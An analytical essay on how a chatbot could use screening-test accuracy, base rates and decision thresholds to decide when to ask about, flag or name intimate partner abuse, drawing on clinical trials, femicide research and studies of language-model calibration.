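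STaT has the best sensitivity of the four, but a positive result is nearly useless as evidence of abuse. At a base rate of 7%, it flags 642 women in 1,000, and only 66 of them have an abusive partner. The wording may be part of the reason. In the version that Paranjape, Liebschutz and Rask (2003) tested on 240 women at an urgent care clinic, the questions begin "Have you been in a relationship where your partner…". A woman who left a violent man ten years ago should answer yes, whatever her present partner is like. When Paranjape and colleagues required three yeses instead of one, specificity rose from 37% to 66%, but sensitivity fell from 95% to 62%. If a chatbot asks "Has a partner ever hit you?" of a user whose boyfriend reads her phone, her answer may be important but give very little evidence about whether he is abusive.

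*Single Question vs Ongoing Violence Assessment Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening* (Nonawzki, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two short tests with a 30-item questionnaire, using 2013 data from an emergency department in Florida. About 7% of the women were positive on both the physical and non-physical parts of the long questionnaire. The four-item test had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 93%. Of the 22 women it flagged, 9 were also positive on the long questionnaire. The other test, a single question about having been hit or otherwise hurt, missed 7 of the 15 abused women in its group.

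The figures in the table are also less certain than they look. Most of these tests have only one study behind them, and results vary widely between tests. Feltner and colleagues found that tests for violence against women in the past year had sensitivities from 26% to 87% and specificities from 80% to 97%. Tests for current violence had sensitivities from 12% to 94% and specificities from 38% to 100%. The one study of men had 53 participants, and HITS detected only 30% of the psychological abuse they reported.

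Results can vary just as much for a single test. *Abuse and mental disorders among women at walk-in clinics in Trinidad* cites early results in which WAST-Short, the first two questions of WAST, correctly identified 92% of abused women and 100% of those who hadn't been abused. But when *Screening for intimate partner violence during pregnancy* (Zapata-Calvente, Megías and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 592 pregnant women in Spain, asking about the time before the pregnancy, it identified only 26% of those who had experienced violence. Requiring one positive answer instead of two raised that to 59% but reduced specificity from 96% to 73%.

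Some apparent errors also come from the definition of abuse. *Who is identified by screening for intimate partner violence?* (2008) covers the 5,607 women in Ontario whose results were used to calculate WAST's accuracy figures. WAST flagged 22% of them, but only 14% counted as abused on the Composite Abuse Scale. About 540 of the 1,240 flags were wrong by that measure, and the paper concludes that screening "may overidentify" partner violence. But the study was part of a trial that used the scale's stricter cut-off of 7, and some of those 540 women might have counted as abused at the HARK study's cut-off of 3.

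### One more question about the phone

Go back to the 140 women who sent the phone message, 60 with an abusive partner and 80 without. Suppose the chatbot asks each of them what happens when she won't let him look, and suppose the answers are as accurate as WAST. (This is generous, since WAST has eight questions.)

| | Abusive partner | No abusive partner | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
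| Worrying answer | 52 | 9 | 86% |
| Reassuring answer | 8 | 71 | 10% |

Before the question, the chatbot's estimate of the chance of abuse was 43% for everyone. Afterwards, it has two estimates, depending on the answer, and they are far enough apart to justify different replies. Eight women with an abusive partner are still in the row with the lower estimate.

The starting figures were assumptions, so it is worth seeing how much they matter. This table gives the probability of abuse after the first message alone, before any further question:

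| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 86% |

The estimates range from 10% to 86%, and none of the assumptions behind them is absurd. The 43% figure shows how the calculation works, but it would be silly to program it into a chatbot.

### When one person supplies all the evidence

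The woman decided what to put in her message, and that changes how strong it is as evidence. The calculation doesn't account for this because it treats the message like a test result.

Anna, still cross with her boyfriend, might leave out the birthday dinner and that she reads his phone too. Her message would then look just like Carla's. If enough people in ordinary relationships leave out such details, even without lying, the message becomes weaker evidence of abuse. Suppose 160 of the 800 women without an abusive partner would send it, instead of 80. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and the probability of abuse falls from 43% to 27%.

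Victims also leave things out, which has the opposite effect. Feltner and colleagues list fear and stigma among the reasons. Carla might write that her boyfriend gets "a bit moody" and not mention the friends she has stopped seeing. So a mild account is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and a reassuring answer to a direct question may be too. The 10% in the earlier table assumes that the follow-up question identifies 87% of the women with an abusive partner. If half of all these women play down the abuse instead, 30 of them give a reassuring answer, along with 71 of the other women, and the probability of abuse after that answer is about 30%.

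Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among women with abusive partners, and separately among women without them, one answer doesn't help to predict the next. Answers about a relationship are rarely independent. A woman whose partner hits her is usually afraid of him as well, so the second answer partly repeats the first. In the HARK study, exactly one yes had a likelihood ratio of 9. If a second yes were independent evidence of the same strength, two together would have a ratio of about 81. Sohal and colleagues found a ratio of 14.6 for exactly two. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 49, but even 49 is well below 81.

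This problem is probably worse in free text. "He reads my phone", "he went through my messages" and "I have no privacy" can all describe the same incident. A new detail helps most when it would differ between an abusive relationship and a non-abusive one, such as whether she can read his phone as freely as he reads hers.

The 86% figure has the same weakness. If Anna was cross enough to leave out the birthday dinner, she may still be cross when she answers the follow-up question. If a worrying answer has a likelihood ratio of only 3 once the chatbot has read the first message, the probability rises to 69% rather than 86%.

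### Headline accuracy and chosen samples

In *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*, Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate the risk of abuse from women's hospital records rather than their answers to questions. The records included diagnoses, prescriptions, scans and doctors' notes. NIH's *AI tool predicts patients at risk of intimate partner violence* (2026) describes the best model as 88% accurate.

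The paper reports an area under the curve of 0.88. This means that if someone picks one woman at random from the abused group and one from the comparison group, the model gives the abused woman the higher score about 88% of the time. The figure measures how well the model ranks people, not the share of women it classifies correctly or the share of its flags that are right.

The sample contained 841 women who had enrolled at a hospital's domestic abuse centre and 5,212 comparison patients. Because the researchers matched roughly six comparison patients to each case, about 14% of the sample counted as abused, and a program that never flagged anybody would have been 86% accurate.

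At the cut-off the researchers chose, sensitivity and specificity were both above 73%. Taking 73% for each, about 30% of flags would be right in a group with the sample's 14% share of abuse, and about 17% in a group where the share is 7%. Gu and colleagues adjusted the model's risk scores to behave like true probabilities, but that adjustment also depends on how common abuse is among the patients. A score of 50% in a group with 14% abuse corresponds to about 32% in a group with 7%, even if the model ranks patients equally well in both. Correcting the scores is easy when the new base rate is known, but nobody knows the rate for chatbot users.

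The choice of patients matters as well as their number. The abused women had mostly sought help or been referred by a clinician, and the researchers removed anyone with a recorded diagnosis of abuse from the comparison group, which left out many of the hard cases in between. Sohal and colleagues criticise an early questionnaire for a similar reason. It could distinguish self-identified survivors from non-abused patients but had not been shown to identify abused women in an ordinary practice. The hospital model held up reasonably well on other patients, with an area under the curve of 0.82 at a second hospital and 0.84 among women with a diagnosis of abuse who had not gone to the centre. Some of its apparent errors may have been correct, since Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the work, notes that the comparison patients may have included women who never reported their abuse.

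The paper also reports that the model detected 80.6% of cases in a later group before the women came forward, often years earlier. It counts a woman as detected from the first date the model flagged her. But the model makes a new prediction each day a patient has contact with the hospital, so a woman with many visits has many chances to be flagged, whether or not her partner is abusive. Gu and colleagues say that the true share of patients who are abused is unknown and that the model needs testing on female patients in general before clinical use. They intend it to prompt a conversation, not to give a diagnosis.

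Tests of chatbots can mislead in the same way if researchers write half of the test conversations about abusive relationships. A chatbot as accurate as WAST would be right in 89% of its flags on such a test, but in only 37% among users with a 7% base rate of abuse.

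## How to calculate when a warning is justified

In the worked example, the chance of abuse was 43% after the phone message. A reply can be justified even when abuse is less likely than not, because the threshold depends on how much good and harm that particular reply would do. In an example from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a bank may block a large card payment that is probably legitimate because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer. Similarly, a 43% chance could be more than enough to justify asking the woman whether she is afraid, but far too low to justify telling her that her boyfriend is abusive.

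### Deriving the threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for doctors who have to decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which works for a chatbot's reply too. It needs three numbers:

- *p* is the probability that the relationship is abusive.
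- *B* is the good the reply does if the relationship is abusive, compared with leaving it out.
- *H* is the harm the reply does if the relationship is not abusive, again compared with leaving it out.

The reply does good *B* with probability *p* and harm *H* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth giving when the expected good is larger than the expected harm:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, so:

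*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the good and the harm are the same size, the threshold is 50%. If the good is four times the harm, it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The units don't matter, because doubling both numbers doesn't change the threshold.

### What the reply averts

The case for a warning depends partly on whether it would help, so the severity of abuse alone doesn't justify a very low threshold for giving one.

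Suppose that living with an abusive partner does 100 units of harm, and that telling a woman "this is abuse" reduces the average harm to 98, because a few women act on the warning and most don't. Suppose also that the same warning does 3 units of harm in a relationship that isn't abusive.

| Harm in total | The relationship is abusive | The relationship is not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot says "this is abuse"** | 98 | 3 |
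| **The chatbot leaves it out** | 100 | 0 |

*B* is 100 − 98, or 2, and *H* is 3, so the threshold is 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%. Using the whole 100 as *B* would assume that the warning ends the abuse. The threshold would then be about 3%, and the chatbot would tell nearly everyone who complained about a boyfriend that he was abusive.

Textbook versions of the formula make this mistake easy because they often set the cost of a correct answer at zero, which may be fine for a spam filter. Elkan finds a similar error in a well-known set of German loan data, where the cost of refusing a loan is 0 for a bad customer and 1 for a good one. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same, and the costs differ only because they were measured from different starting points.

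The severity of abuse does matter if a reply averts a share of the harm rather than a fixed amount. If the sentence averts 2% of the harm and the harm is 1,000 units, *B* is 20 and the threshold falls to 13%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. It is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%, because the drug would work better against an equally bad disease.

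*B* also has to account for any harm the reply does to women who are being abused. If a controlling boyfriend reads the chatbot's reply and punishes his girlfriend for it, the harm to her reduces *B*. It doesn't belong in *H*, which covers only relationships that aren't abusive.

The probability and the good must also refer to the same thing. If two days of silence counts as abuse, *p* goes up, but the average good done by a helpline number probably goes down, which raises the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about a related mistake, counting the same risk twice. In their example, a blood thinner for people who have already had a clot prevents about 81% of further clots and causes major bleeding in 4.8% of patients. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 5.9%. Without the drug, 7.1% of patients have another clot, and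 multiplying the 81% by that risk wrongly raises the threshold to 83%. A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by letting *p* stand for the chance that a boyfriend will injure the user, and then reducing *B* because most such boyfriends never injure anyone.

### Three replies to the phone message

The values in this table are invented, like the 43%. One unit is the harm of asking a woman in an ordinary relationship whether she is afraid of her boyfriend. Each row is something the chatbot could add to a reply that already includes everything in the rows above. The last three columns apply the values to the 140 women who sent the phone message, 60 of whom have an abusive partner.

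| Addition to the reply | *H* | *B* | Threshold | Good done to the 60 | Harm done to the 80 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether she is afraid of him | 1 | 20 | 5% | 1,200 | 80 | +1,120 |
| Name a warning sign and offer a helpline | 1 | 4 | 20% | 240 | 80 | +160 |
| State "this is abuse" | 3 | 2 | 60% | 120 | 240 | −120 |

Asking has a high *B* because her answer affects everything the chatbot says next. Naming a warning sign helps less, but it gives her somewhere to turn. Stating plainly that the relationship is abusive adds little for a woman who already has the helpline number, and it could seriously damage a relationship that was only going through a bad week. At 43%, the question and the warning sign are justified, but the plain statement isn't.

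The rows need to be additions. If the last row described a verdict given *instead of* the warning sign, it would do less good and more harm, so it would be the worse choice at any probability, even 99%. Elkan calls an option like that "dominated". A reply that passes its own threshold is better than leaving it out, but another reply may be better still. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* states the same limitation when it notes that Pauker and Kassirer's rule assumes two possible states and two possible actions.

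A follow-up question can change which replies are justified. In the earlier example, 52 of the 61 women who gave a worrying answer had an abusive partner. Across all 61, the plain statement does 104 units of good and 27 of harm, so it is now worth adding. Only 8 of the 79 women who gave a reassuring answer had an abusive partner, and naming a warning sign to that group would do more harm than good.

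Pauker and Kassirer returned to this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which has one threshold for doing a test and a higher one for treating without it. Both can be worked out for the statement "this is abuse", if the follow-up question is as accurate as WAST, the eight-question screening tool, and costs nothing to ask. Below a 16% chance of abuse, even a worrying answer would leave the probability under 60%, so no answer could justify the statement. Above 91%, even a reassuring answer would leave it over 60%. In between, the chatbot should ask first. (The question about fear has a threshold of only 5% because her answer is useful for more than deciding on a verdict.)

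### When a reply does no good

Suppose a chatbot is considering urging a user to leave her partner tonight. Leaving can be the most dangerous point in an abusive relationship, so leaving suddenly may, on average, do no good or even cause harm.

If *B* is zero, the threshold is *H* / *H*, or 100%, which only certainty could reach. If *B* is negative, the advice does harm whether or not he is abusive, so the chatbot should never give it. But the formula can then produce the opposite result. With *H* at 3 and *B* at −5, the threshold is −150%, which every estimate exceeds, so a program that didn't check for a negative *B* would tell every user to leave tonight. Elkan's derivation avoids this by first requiring that a wrong response is always worse than the right one.

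A negative *B* means that a chatbot shouldn't urge a woman to leave at once if it can't tell whether she has a safe place to go and a plan for getting there. Because *B* is an average, a woman who has both may still benefit a great deal from leaving.

### Choosing a cut-off on a test

The same reasoning applies to a test with an adjustable cut-off, such as HARK, the four-question screening test. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of abusive relationships that the test flags against the share of other relationships that it wrongly flags at each cut-off. HARK's curve has a point for each number of yes answers that a clinic might require.

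The curve shows the available trade-offs, but choosing among them requires knowing *H* and *B*. In the HARK study, lowering the cut-off from two yes answers to one flags 22 more women, 16 of them abused. Abuse is therefore 73% likely in this extra group, so flagging them makes sense for any reply with a threshold below 73%, which includes all three replies in the table.

In a population with a 7% base rate, only about 40% of the women with exactly one yes would have an abusive partner, and about 52% of those with exactly two, so a reply with a 60% threshold would require three. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, at the best cut-off, the slope of the ROC curve equals *H*/*B* divided by the odds of the condition in the group. The cut-off should therefore be stricter when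 the condition is rarer or the reply is more harmful.

Decision-curve analysis compares whole tests in this way. It counts the correct flags and subtracts the wrong ones, after multiplying the wrong ones by *H*/*B*. Vickers and colleagues liken this ratio to an exchange rate, because it converts wrong flags into the same currency as correct ones. The result is called net benefit. This table gives it for 1,000 women, 200 of whom have an abusive partner, using the accuracy figures already given for HARK, WAST and the three-question STaT:

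| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | At 20% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everybody | 200 | 800 | 160 | 0 | −1,000 |
| STaT | 188 | 496 | 163 | 64 | −556 |
| WAST | 174 | 88 | 170 | 152 | 42 |
| HARK | 160 | 40 | 158 | 150 | 100 |

WAST is slightly better for the two milder replies, and HARK is much better for a verdict. At the 5% threshold, flagging everybody is better than using HARK, because the reply does so little harm that sparing people from it doesn't justify missing 40 abused women. A decision curve is a graph of these net benefits across a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues call using it to pick the threshold a fundamental misunderstanding. People have to decide first which thresholds are reasonable, based on the harms of missing abuse and of wrongly flagging it, and then see which test does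 best at those thresholds.

### Working backwards from a threshold

The formula can also be used in reverse, since anyone who acts at a threshold *t* is behaving as if *B*/*H* were (1 − *t*) / *t*. Vickers and colleagues explain that a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of serious prostate cancer is above 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, if a chatbot tells users they are being abused whenever the chance is above 10%, its developer is in effect assuming that saying so does nine times as much good in an abusive relationship as harm in an ordinary one. That assumption is much easier to debate than whether the chatbot is "too suspicious".

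Organisations seldom state how many false alarms they consider as bad as one missed case. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) observes that most justice systems never say which kind of error is worse, or by how much. *Developing a Practical Forecasting Screener for Domestic Violence Incidents* (Berk, Sorenson and He, 2004) reports that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, when asked, thought that missing a household that would call again was about as bad as wrongly expecting a call from several others, but couldn't give a figure. The researchers therefore tried ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. About 21% of the households called again within three months. With no other information, the best policy is to expect another call from nobody if the ratio is below about 3.8, and from everybody if it is above, so an answer of "several" is too vague to show which policy is better.

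It isn't safe to infer how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm from how many of each a model produces. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events*, Berk and Sorenson (2019) used police records to forecast which people reported for partner violence would injure a partner in a later incident that year. They treated a missed injury as ten times worse than a false alarm. Their model made 763 false alarms and missed 77 injuries, and they took this ratio of about ten to one as a sign that it had met the target. But if a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed injury as 10, the model's errors add up to 1,533. Forecasting no injuries at all would have missed 144, for a total of 1,440, so by this weighting the model was slightly worse than having no model. Berk and Sorenson do call the ratio a placeholder, though, and they were mainly interested in what the most dangerous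 offenders have in common.

A language model has an implied ratio too, even if nobody chose it. Liu and colleagues gave four older open models the medical details of 768 women and had them classify each woman's risk of diabetes as high or low. Without instructions about how bad each kind of error would be, the models classified between 51% and 72% of the women without diabetes as high risk.

### Weak points in the method

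When a patient decides whether to take a blood thinner, she bears the harm of both clots and bleeding, so her own preferences can set the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the threshold falls from 5.9% to 0.3% for someone who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed. With relationship advice, much of the harm of a wrong label may fall on a partner who took no part in the conversation. Suppose that missing real abuse does 2 units of harm and a mistaken "this is abuse" does 3, of which 1 falls on the woman and 2 on her boyfriend. If the chatbot counts only the harm to her, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, and a 43% chance of abuse justifies the statement. If it counts both of them equally, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%, and a 43% chance is too low. The formula doesn't determine how much he should count. *Machine Learning Risk Assessments at Preliminary Arraignments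 for Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) raises the same problem. It reports that many of those involved think it far worse to release someone who turns out to be violent than to detain someone harmless, but also that detention can damage the people detained and their families.

The method doesn't require an exact value for *B*, and putting it at exactly 4 would be false precision. At 43%, a reply is worth giving if its good is more than about one and a third times its harm. A person who can't put a number on either may still be confident that a question about fear meets that condition, and quite unsure whether a verdict does. This is also a reply to people who object that a ruined relationship and a broken jaw can't be measured in the same units. Their objection is stronger if they think certain harms should never be traded at all, because the formula has no place for such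 a rule. But a chatbot still has to reply to the message somehow, and whatever it does at 43% treats one side of the comparison as larger.

In practice, the model's probabilities may be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models how confident they were in their answers. The most accurate model didn't give the most trustworthy confidence figures, and several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence honestly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence generally rose with accuracy but was too high on some tasks, such as logical reasoning. Neither study tested judgments about relationships. A consistent bias in the estimates has the same effect as moving the threshold, as *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves for models deciding whether to act or hand a task to a human.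 If a chatbot's estimates of abuse run 20 percentage points too high, it will report a true probability of 43% as 63% and give the verdict.

A model can rank people correctly by risk and still get the size of the risk wrong. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every patient's predicted cancer risk by ten. Their order stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and turns down a biopsy he needs. The usual remedy is to compare a model's estimates with actual outcomes and correct them, but developers rarely find out which of their users were being abused.

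Models may also fail to weigh the two errors as instructed. Liu and colleagues told the four models how many times worse one error was than the other, in three different wordings. A model should have leaned further towards "high risk" when told that missed cases were worse, and further towards "low risk" when told that false alarms were worse. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both. The two larger models did so only with the original wording.

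Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found similar problems in six newer but small models. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the stakes also shifted their probabilities, although the evidence was the same. Training reduced both problems, and Yamin and colleagues describe the largest current models as fairly coherent already. Still, it seems safer to follow Elkan's advice to get a probability from the model and apply the threshold as a separate calculation.

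Even with a perfect probability, the answer can depend on small changes to costs that somebody made up. If the verdict did 2 units of harm instead of 3, and 3 units of good instead of 2, its threshold would fall from 60% to 40% and it would pass. This table shows what happens to all three replies when both assumed values are wrong by a factor of two:

| Addition to the reply | Threshold as assumed | Half the good, twice the harm | Twice the good, half the harm |
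|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether she is afraid of him | 5% | 17% | 1% |
| Name a warning sign and offer a helpline | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| State "this is abuse" | 60% | 86% | 27% |

At a 43% chance of abuse, asking passes in every column, naming a warning sign passes in all but the middle one, and calling the relationship abusive passes only in the last. Asking holds up best when the assumptions change, but if the real chance of abuse were 10%, it would pass only with the assumed benefits and harms, and not if it did half the good and twice the harm.

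## What a missed case costs and what recognising it achieves

Suppose Carla, who has almost stopped seeing her friends, asks a chatbot about her boyfriend's silences, and it replies that he sounds moody. That mistake causes only the harm that a better reply would have prevented, such as an extra year with him if a helpline would have helped her leave sooner. This harm is *B* in the threshold formula. The values used for *B* so far were invented, and there is much better evidence on the total harm of abuse than on the share that recognising it prevents.

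### How much harm abuse does

Rees, Zweigenthal and Joyner (2014), in *Health sector responses to intimate partner violence*, link abuse to depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, suicide, pain, HIV and premature birth. In one South African study they cite, two-thirds of women with protection orders against a partner had severe symptoms of depression. Some of these problems may have other causes that are more common among abused women, such as poverty. A review of studies that followed women over time found that abuse was associated with new symptoms of depression, so the link isn't only because depressed women end up with abusive partners.

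Rees and colleagues also cite a Canadian estimate that partner violence costs 6.9 billion Canadian dollars a year among women who have recently left the violent partner. Since these women had already left, a reply that persuaded a woman to leave would not prevent all the harm.

Partners commit about 39% of killings of women worldwide, or more than 30,000 a year, according to estimates cited in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Factors Associated with Intimate Partner Femicide*. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* reports that abuse came before 67% to 75% of killings by partners, but that far fewer than 1% of abuse cases end in death. Because abuse is so much more common than killing, recognising a typical case will almost never prevent a death. But a chatbot with millions of users will probably talk to some women who are in mortal danger, and the police may not know about them. A study cited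 in *Heterosexual Intimate Partner Femicide* found that only 29% of women killed by a male partner had previously filed a police report.

### The danger around separation

In *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships*, Campbell, Webster and colleagues compared abused women whose partners killed them with other abused women. They identified 220 killings in 11 US cities from police and medical examiners' records for 1994 to 2000, and interviewed someone who knew about each victim's relationship. For comparison, they phoned random numbers in the same cities and found 343 women whom a partner had physically assaulted or threatened with a weapon in the previous two years.

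This table gives the odds of being killed, relative to abused women who had not separated and whose partner was not highly controlling. Because killings are rare, these odds ratios are close to risk ratios. They are adjusted for other differences between the women, such as whether the partner had a gun.

| | Partner not highly controlling | Partner highly controlling |
|---|---|---|
| **Had not separated** | 1 | 2.9 |
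| **Had separated after living together** | 3.1 | 9.0 |

The ratio of 9 is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 25. It also multiplies a small risk. If 1 in 10,000 women in the comparison group were killed, about 9 in 10,000 women who had left a highly controlling partner would be killed.

Leaving may not account for the whole increase. Women often leave because a partner is becoming more dangerous, so separation can be a sign of danger as well as a cause. When Campbell and colleagues also allowed for stalking and earlier threats, the ratio fell from 9 to about 4. *Losing Control* (Johnson and Hotton, 2003) cites surveys in which violence by past partners was more frequent and more serious than violence by current ones, perhaps partly because the worst relationships are more likely to end. But leaving does seem to provoke some attacks. It triggered about a third of the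 killings, compared with about a tenth of the worst incidents the surviving women described.

The method has other weaknesses. A friend or relative may not know what went on in a relationship, and Campbell and colleagues counted "don't know" as the absence of a risk factor. The surviving women in the most danger may also have been less willing to take part, which would exaggerate the differences between the groups.

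Based on these results, Campbell and colleagues suggest asking whether a partner tries to control all of a woman's daily activities. If she plans to leave, they say, a clinician should warn her not to tell him face to face, but to go while he is out and leave a note or phone him later. A chatbot that thinks Carla's boyfriend is just moody has no reason to give her this warning. The odds ratios don't apply directly to her, though, because her boyfriend has never hit her and the study covered only women who had experienced physical violence or a threat with a weapon. It left out 59 victims aged 18 to 50 because their killers had no known history of physically abusing them.

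### When someone discloses abuse and gets a poor response

A bad reply can also do harm. Rees and colleagues report that abused women want health workers to listen without judging them and to confirm that what is happening is abuse and is wrong. When health workers respond badly, they can harm a woman and make her reluctant to tell anyone again. Most of this research consists of interviews in richer countries, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

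If chatbots have the same effect, telling Carla that her boyfriend's behaviour is normal is worse than not commenting on it. She may be less likely to tell a friend or a doctor afterwards. The earlier calculations compared each reply with leaving it out, so they understate the difference between warning her and wrongly reassuring her. (Correct reassurance is also worth something to Anna, who only had a row with her boyfriend, so this doesn't settle what the threshold should be.)

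### Three trials of screening

Researchers have tested recognition most directly in three randomised trials that compared screening with no screening.

In *Effect of Screening for Partner Violence on Women's Quality of Life*, Klevens, Kee and colleagues divided 2,708 women at ten clinics in Illinois into three groups. Women in the screening group used a computer to answer three questions about violence and safety. Those who gave a worrying answer watched a short video in which an advocate encouraged them to seek help, and they took home a list of hotlines, shelters and other services. The second group received the same list without answering any questions. The control group received only a list of general services, such as legal aid.

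Koziol-McLain, Garrett and colleagues (2010), in *A randomized controlled trial of a brief emergency department intimate partner violence screening intervention*, recruited 399 women at a New Zealand emergency department and followed up 344. A researcher asked the women in the screening group three questions. Those who reported abuse heard that violence was unacceptable, answered further questions about their safety and received information about where to get help. The whole intervention took three to seven minutes, according to NEJM Clinician.

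*Screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (2009) covered 6,743 women at 26 clinics and emergency departments in Ontario. The screening group filled in WAST, the eight-question screening tool, before their appointment. If a woman's answers suggested abuse, her clinician saw the result and decided what to do. The other women filled in WAST afterwards. The researchers then followed the 707 women from both groups who had disclosed abuse in the past year.

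| Trial | Women | Follow-up | Violence with screening | Violence without screening | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 2,708 | 1 year | 10.2% | 8.8% | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) |
| New Zealand | 344 | 3 months | 12.0% | 13.6% | 0.86 (0.39 to 1.92) |
| Ontario | 707 | 18 months | 46% | 53% | 0.82 (0.32 to 2.12) |

The percentages are much higher in Ontario because that trial followed only women who had already reported abuse. The Illinois figures compare the screening group with the control group, and count women who reported violence both in the year before the trial and in the year after it began. An odds ratio below 1 favours screening, but all three intervals include 1, so none of the trials found a significant reduction in violence. Quality of life was no better among screened women in Illinois. It was slightly better among those in Ontario, but the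 difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for women who dropped out.

More than 40% of the women in the Ontario trial dropped out. Feltner and colleagues note that women in the control group also received a card with the contact details of local services. I.M. Matters (2012) adds that researchers questioned these women extensively about partner violence for 18 months, and that violence and symptoms of trauma fell in both groups. The trial can't show whether the questioning helped both groups or the women were recovering anyway.

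The trials were also too small to detect a modest benefit. In the earlier example, telling a woman "this is abuse" was assumed to avert 2% of the harm. If screening reduced the 53% in Ontario by the same proportion, to about 52%, a trial would need roughly 35,000 abused women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Such a small benefit could still justify a reply that takes little effort and does almost no harm. The trials are good evidence against a dramatic effect, but they can't establish that *B* is zero.

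Cochrane's *Screening women for intimate partner violence in healthcare settings*, a 2015 review of 13 trials, helps to show how the benefit of screening can be lost after abuse is identified. In the eight trials that measured identification, screening roughly tripled the odds that health workers would identify an abused woman. Only two trials measured referrals to support services in a comparable way, and they didn't show a clear increase. A woman who gets a referral may still not use it. In the Illinois trial, only about one in ten of the abused women who remembered getting a list of services used it to contact one. Among women who had reported violence in the year before the trial, 23 of 120 in the screening group contacted a partner violence agency, compared with 12 of 110 in the control group. The difference favours screening but could be due to chance.

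McLennan and MacMillan (2016) argue in *Routine primary care screening for intimate partner violence* that accurate screening does not necessarily do good. They want clinicians to ask about abuse when they see signs of it, and to be able to offer help. They also note that a correct result can cause harm, for example if it leads to a child protection inquiry that alerts a violent partner. Two of the three trials looked for harms and found none, but the only one that clearly planned to measure them did so within two weeks of screening. Health authorities have drawn different conclusions from the same results, and some still recommend screening everyone.

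### Help that reduced violence

Feltner and colleagues reviewed 13 trials of help for women whom screening had identified as abused or at risk. Two found a significant reduction in overall violence, and both involved repeated contact with women who were pregnant or had just given birth.

The DOVE programme added sessions on partner violence to ordinary home visits for pregnant women on low incomes. A visitor held three sessions during pregnancy and three after the birth, each lasting 15 to 25 minutes. According to *Infusing Technology Into Perinatal Home Visitation in the United States*, the sessions covered types of abuse, the risk of homicide, safety planning and local services. In a trial with 239 women, those who had the extra sessions reported less violence over two years than those who had only the usual visits. The difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

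In Washington, DC, counsellors met African American women four to eight times during pregnancy and twice afterwards. Among the roughly 300 women who reported partner violence at the start, the odds of further violence were about half as high with counselling as without it (odds ratio 0.48, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.80). Two women in the counselling group had very premature babies, compared with nine in the other group. But the counsellors also dealt with smoking and depression, and most of the abused women were depressed, so the better birth outcomes may have come from treating the depression.

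Results from other home-visiting programmes are mixed. *Effect of Nurse Home Visits vs. Usual Care* (Mejdoubi, van den Heijkant and colleagues, 2013) tested nurse visits with 460 disadvantaged Dutch women under 26 who were pregnant with their first child. According to *Home Visiting Interventions and Their Impact on Mental Health*, those visits also reduced violence, but an early reduction in a Hawaiian programme didn't last.

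The evidence that more contact helps is mixed. In Hong Kong, a single 30-minute session with a midwife was followed by less psychological abuse and less minor physical violence, but no reduction in severe violence. In Australia, doctors offered up to six counselling sessions to women who were afraid of their partners. A year later, those women were less depressed than women who had received usual care, but they reported no less violence. None of the four trials outside pregnancy that measured overall violence, or physical and sexual violence combined, found a significant difference.

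Even women who have already sought help may need a lot of it. *A systematic review of intimate partner violence interventions* describes a 1992 trial with 141 women who had stayed at a shelter. An advocate worked with some of them for 10 to 12 weeks after they left. These women had a better quality of life and more social support than those without an advocate. About 40% of them experienced further physical violence, compared with 51% of the other group, but in a trial of this size the difference could be due to chance.

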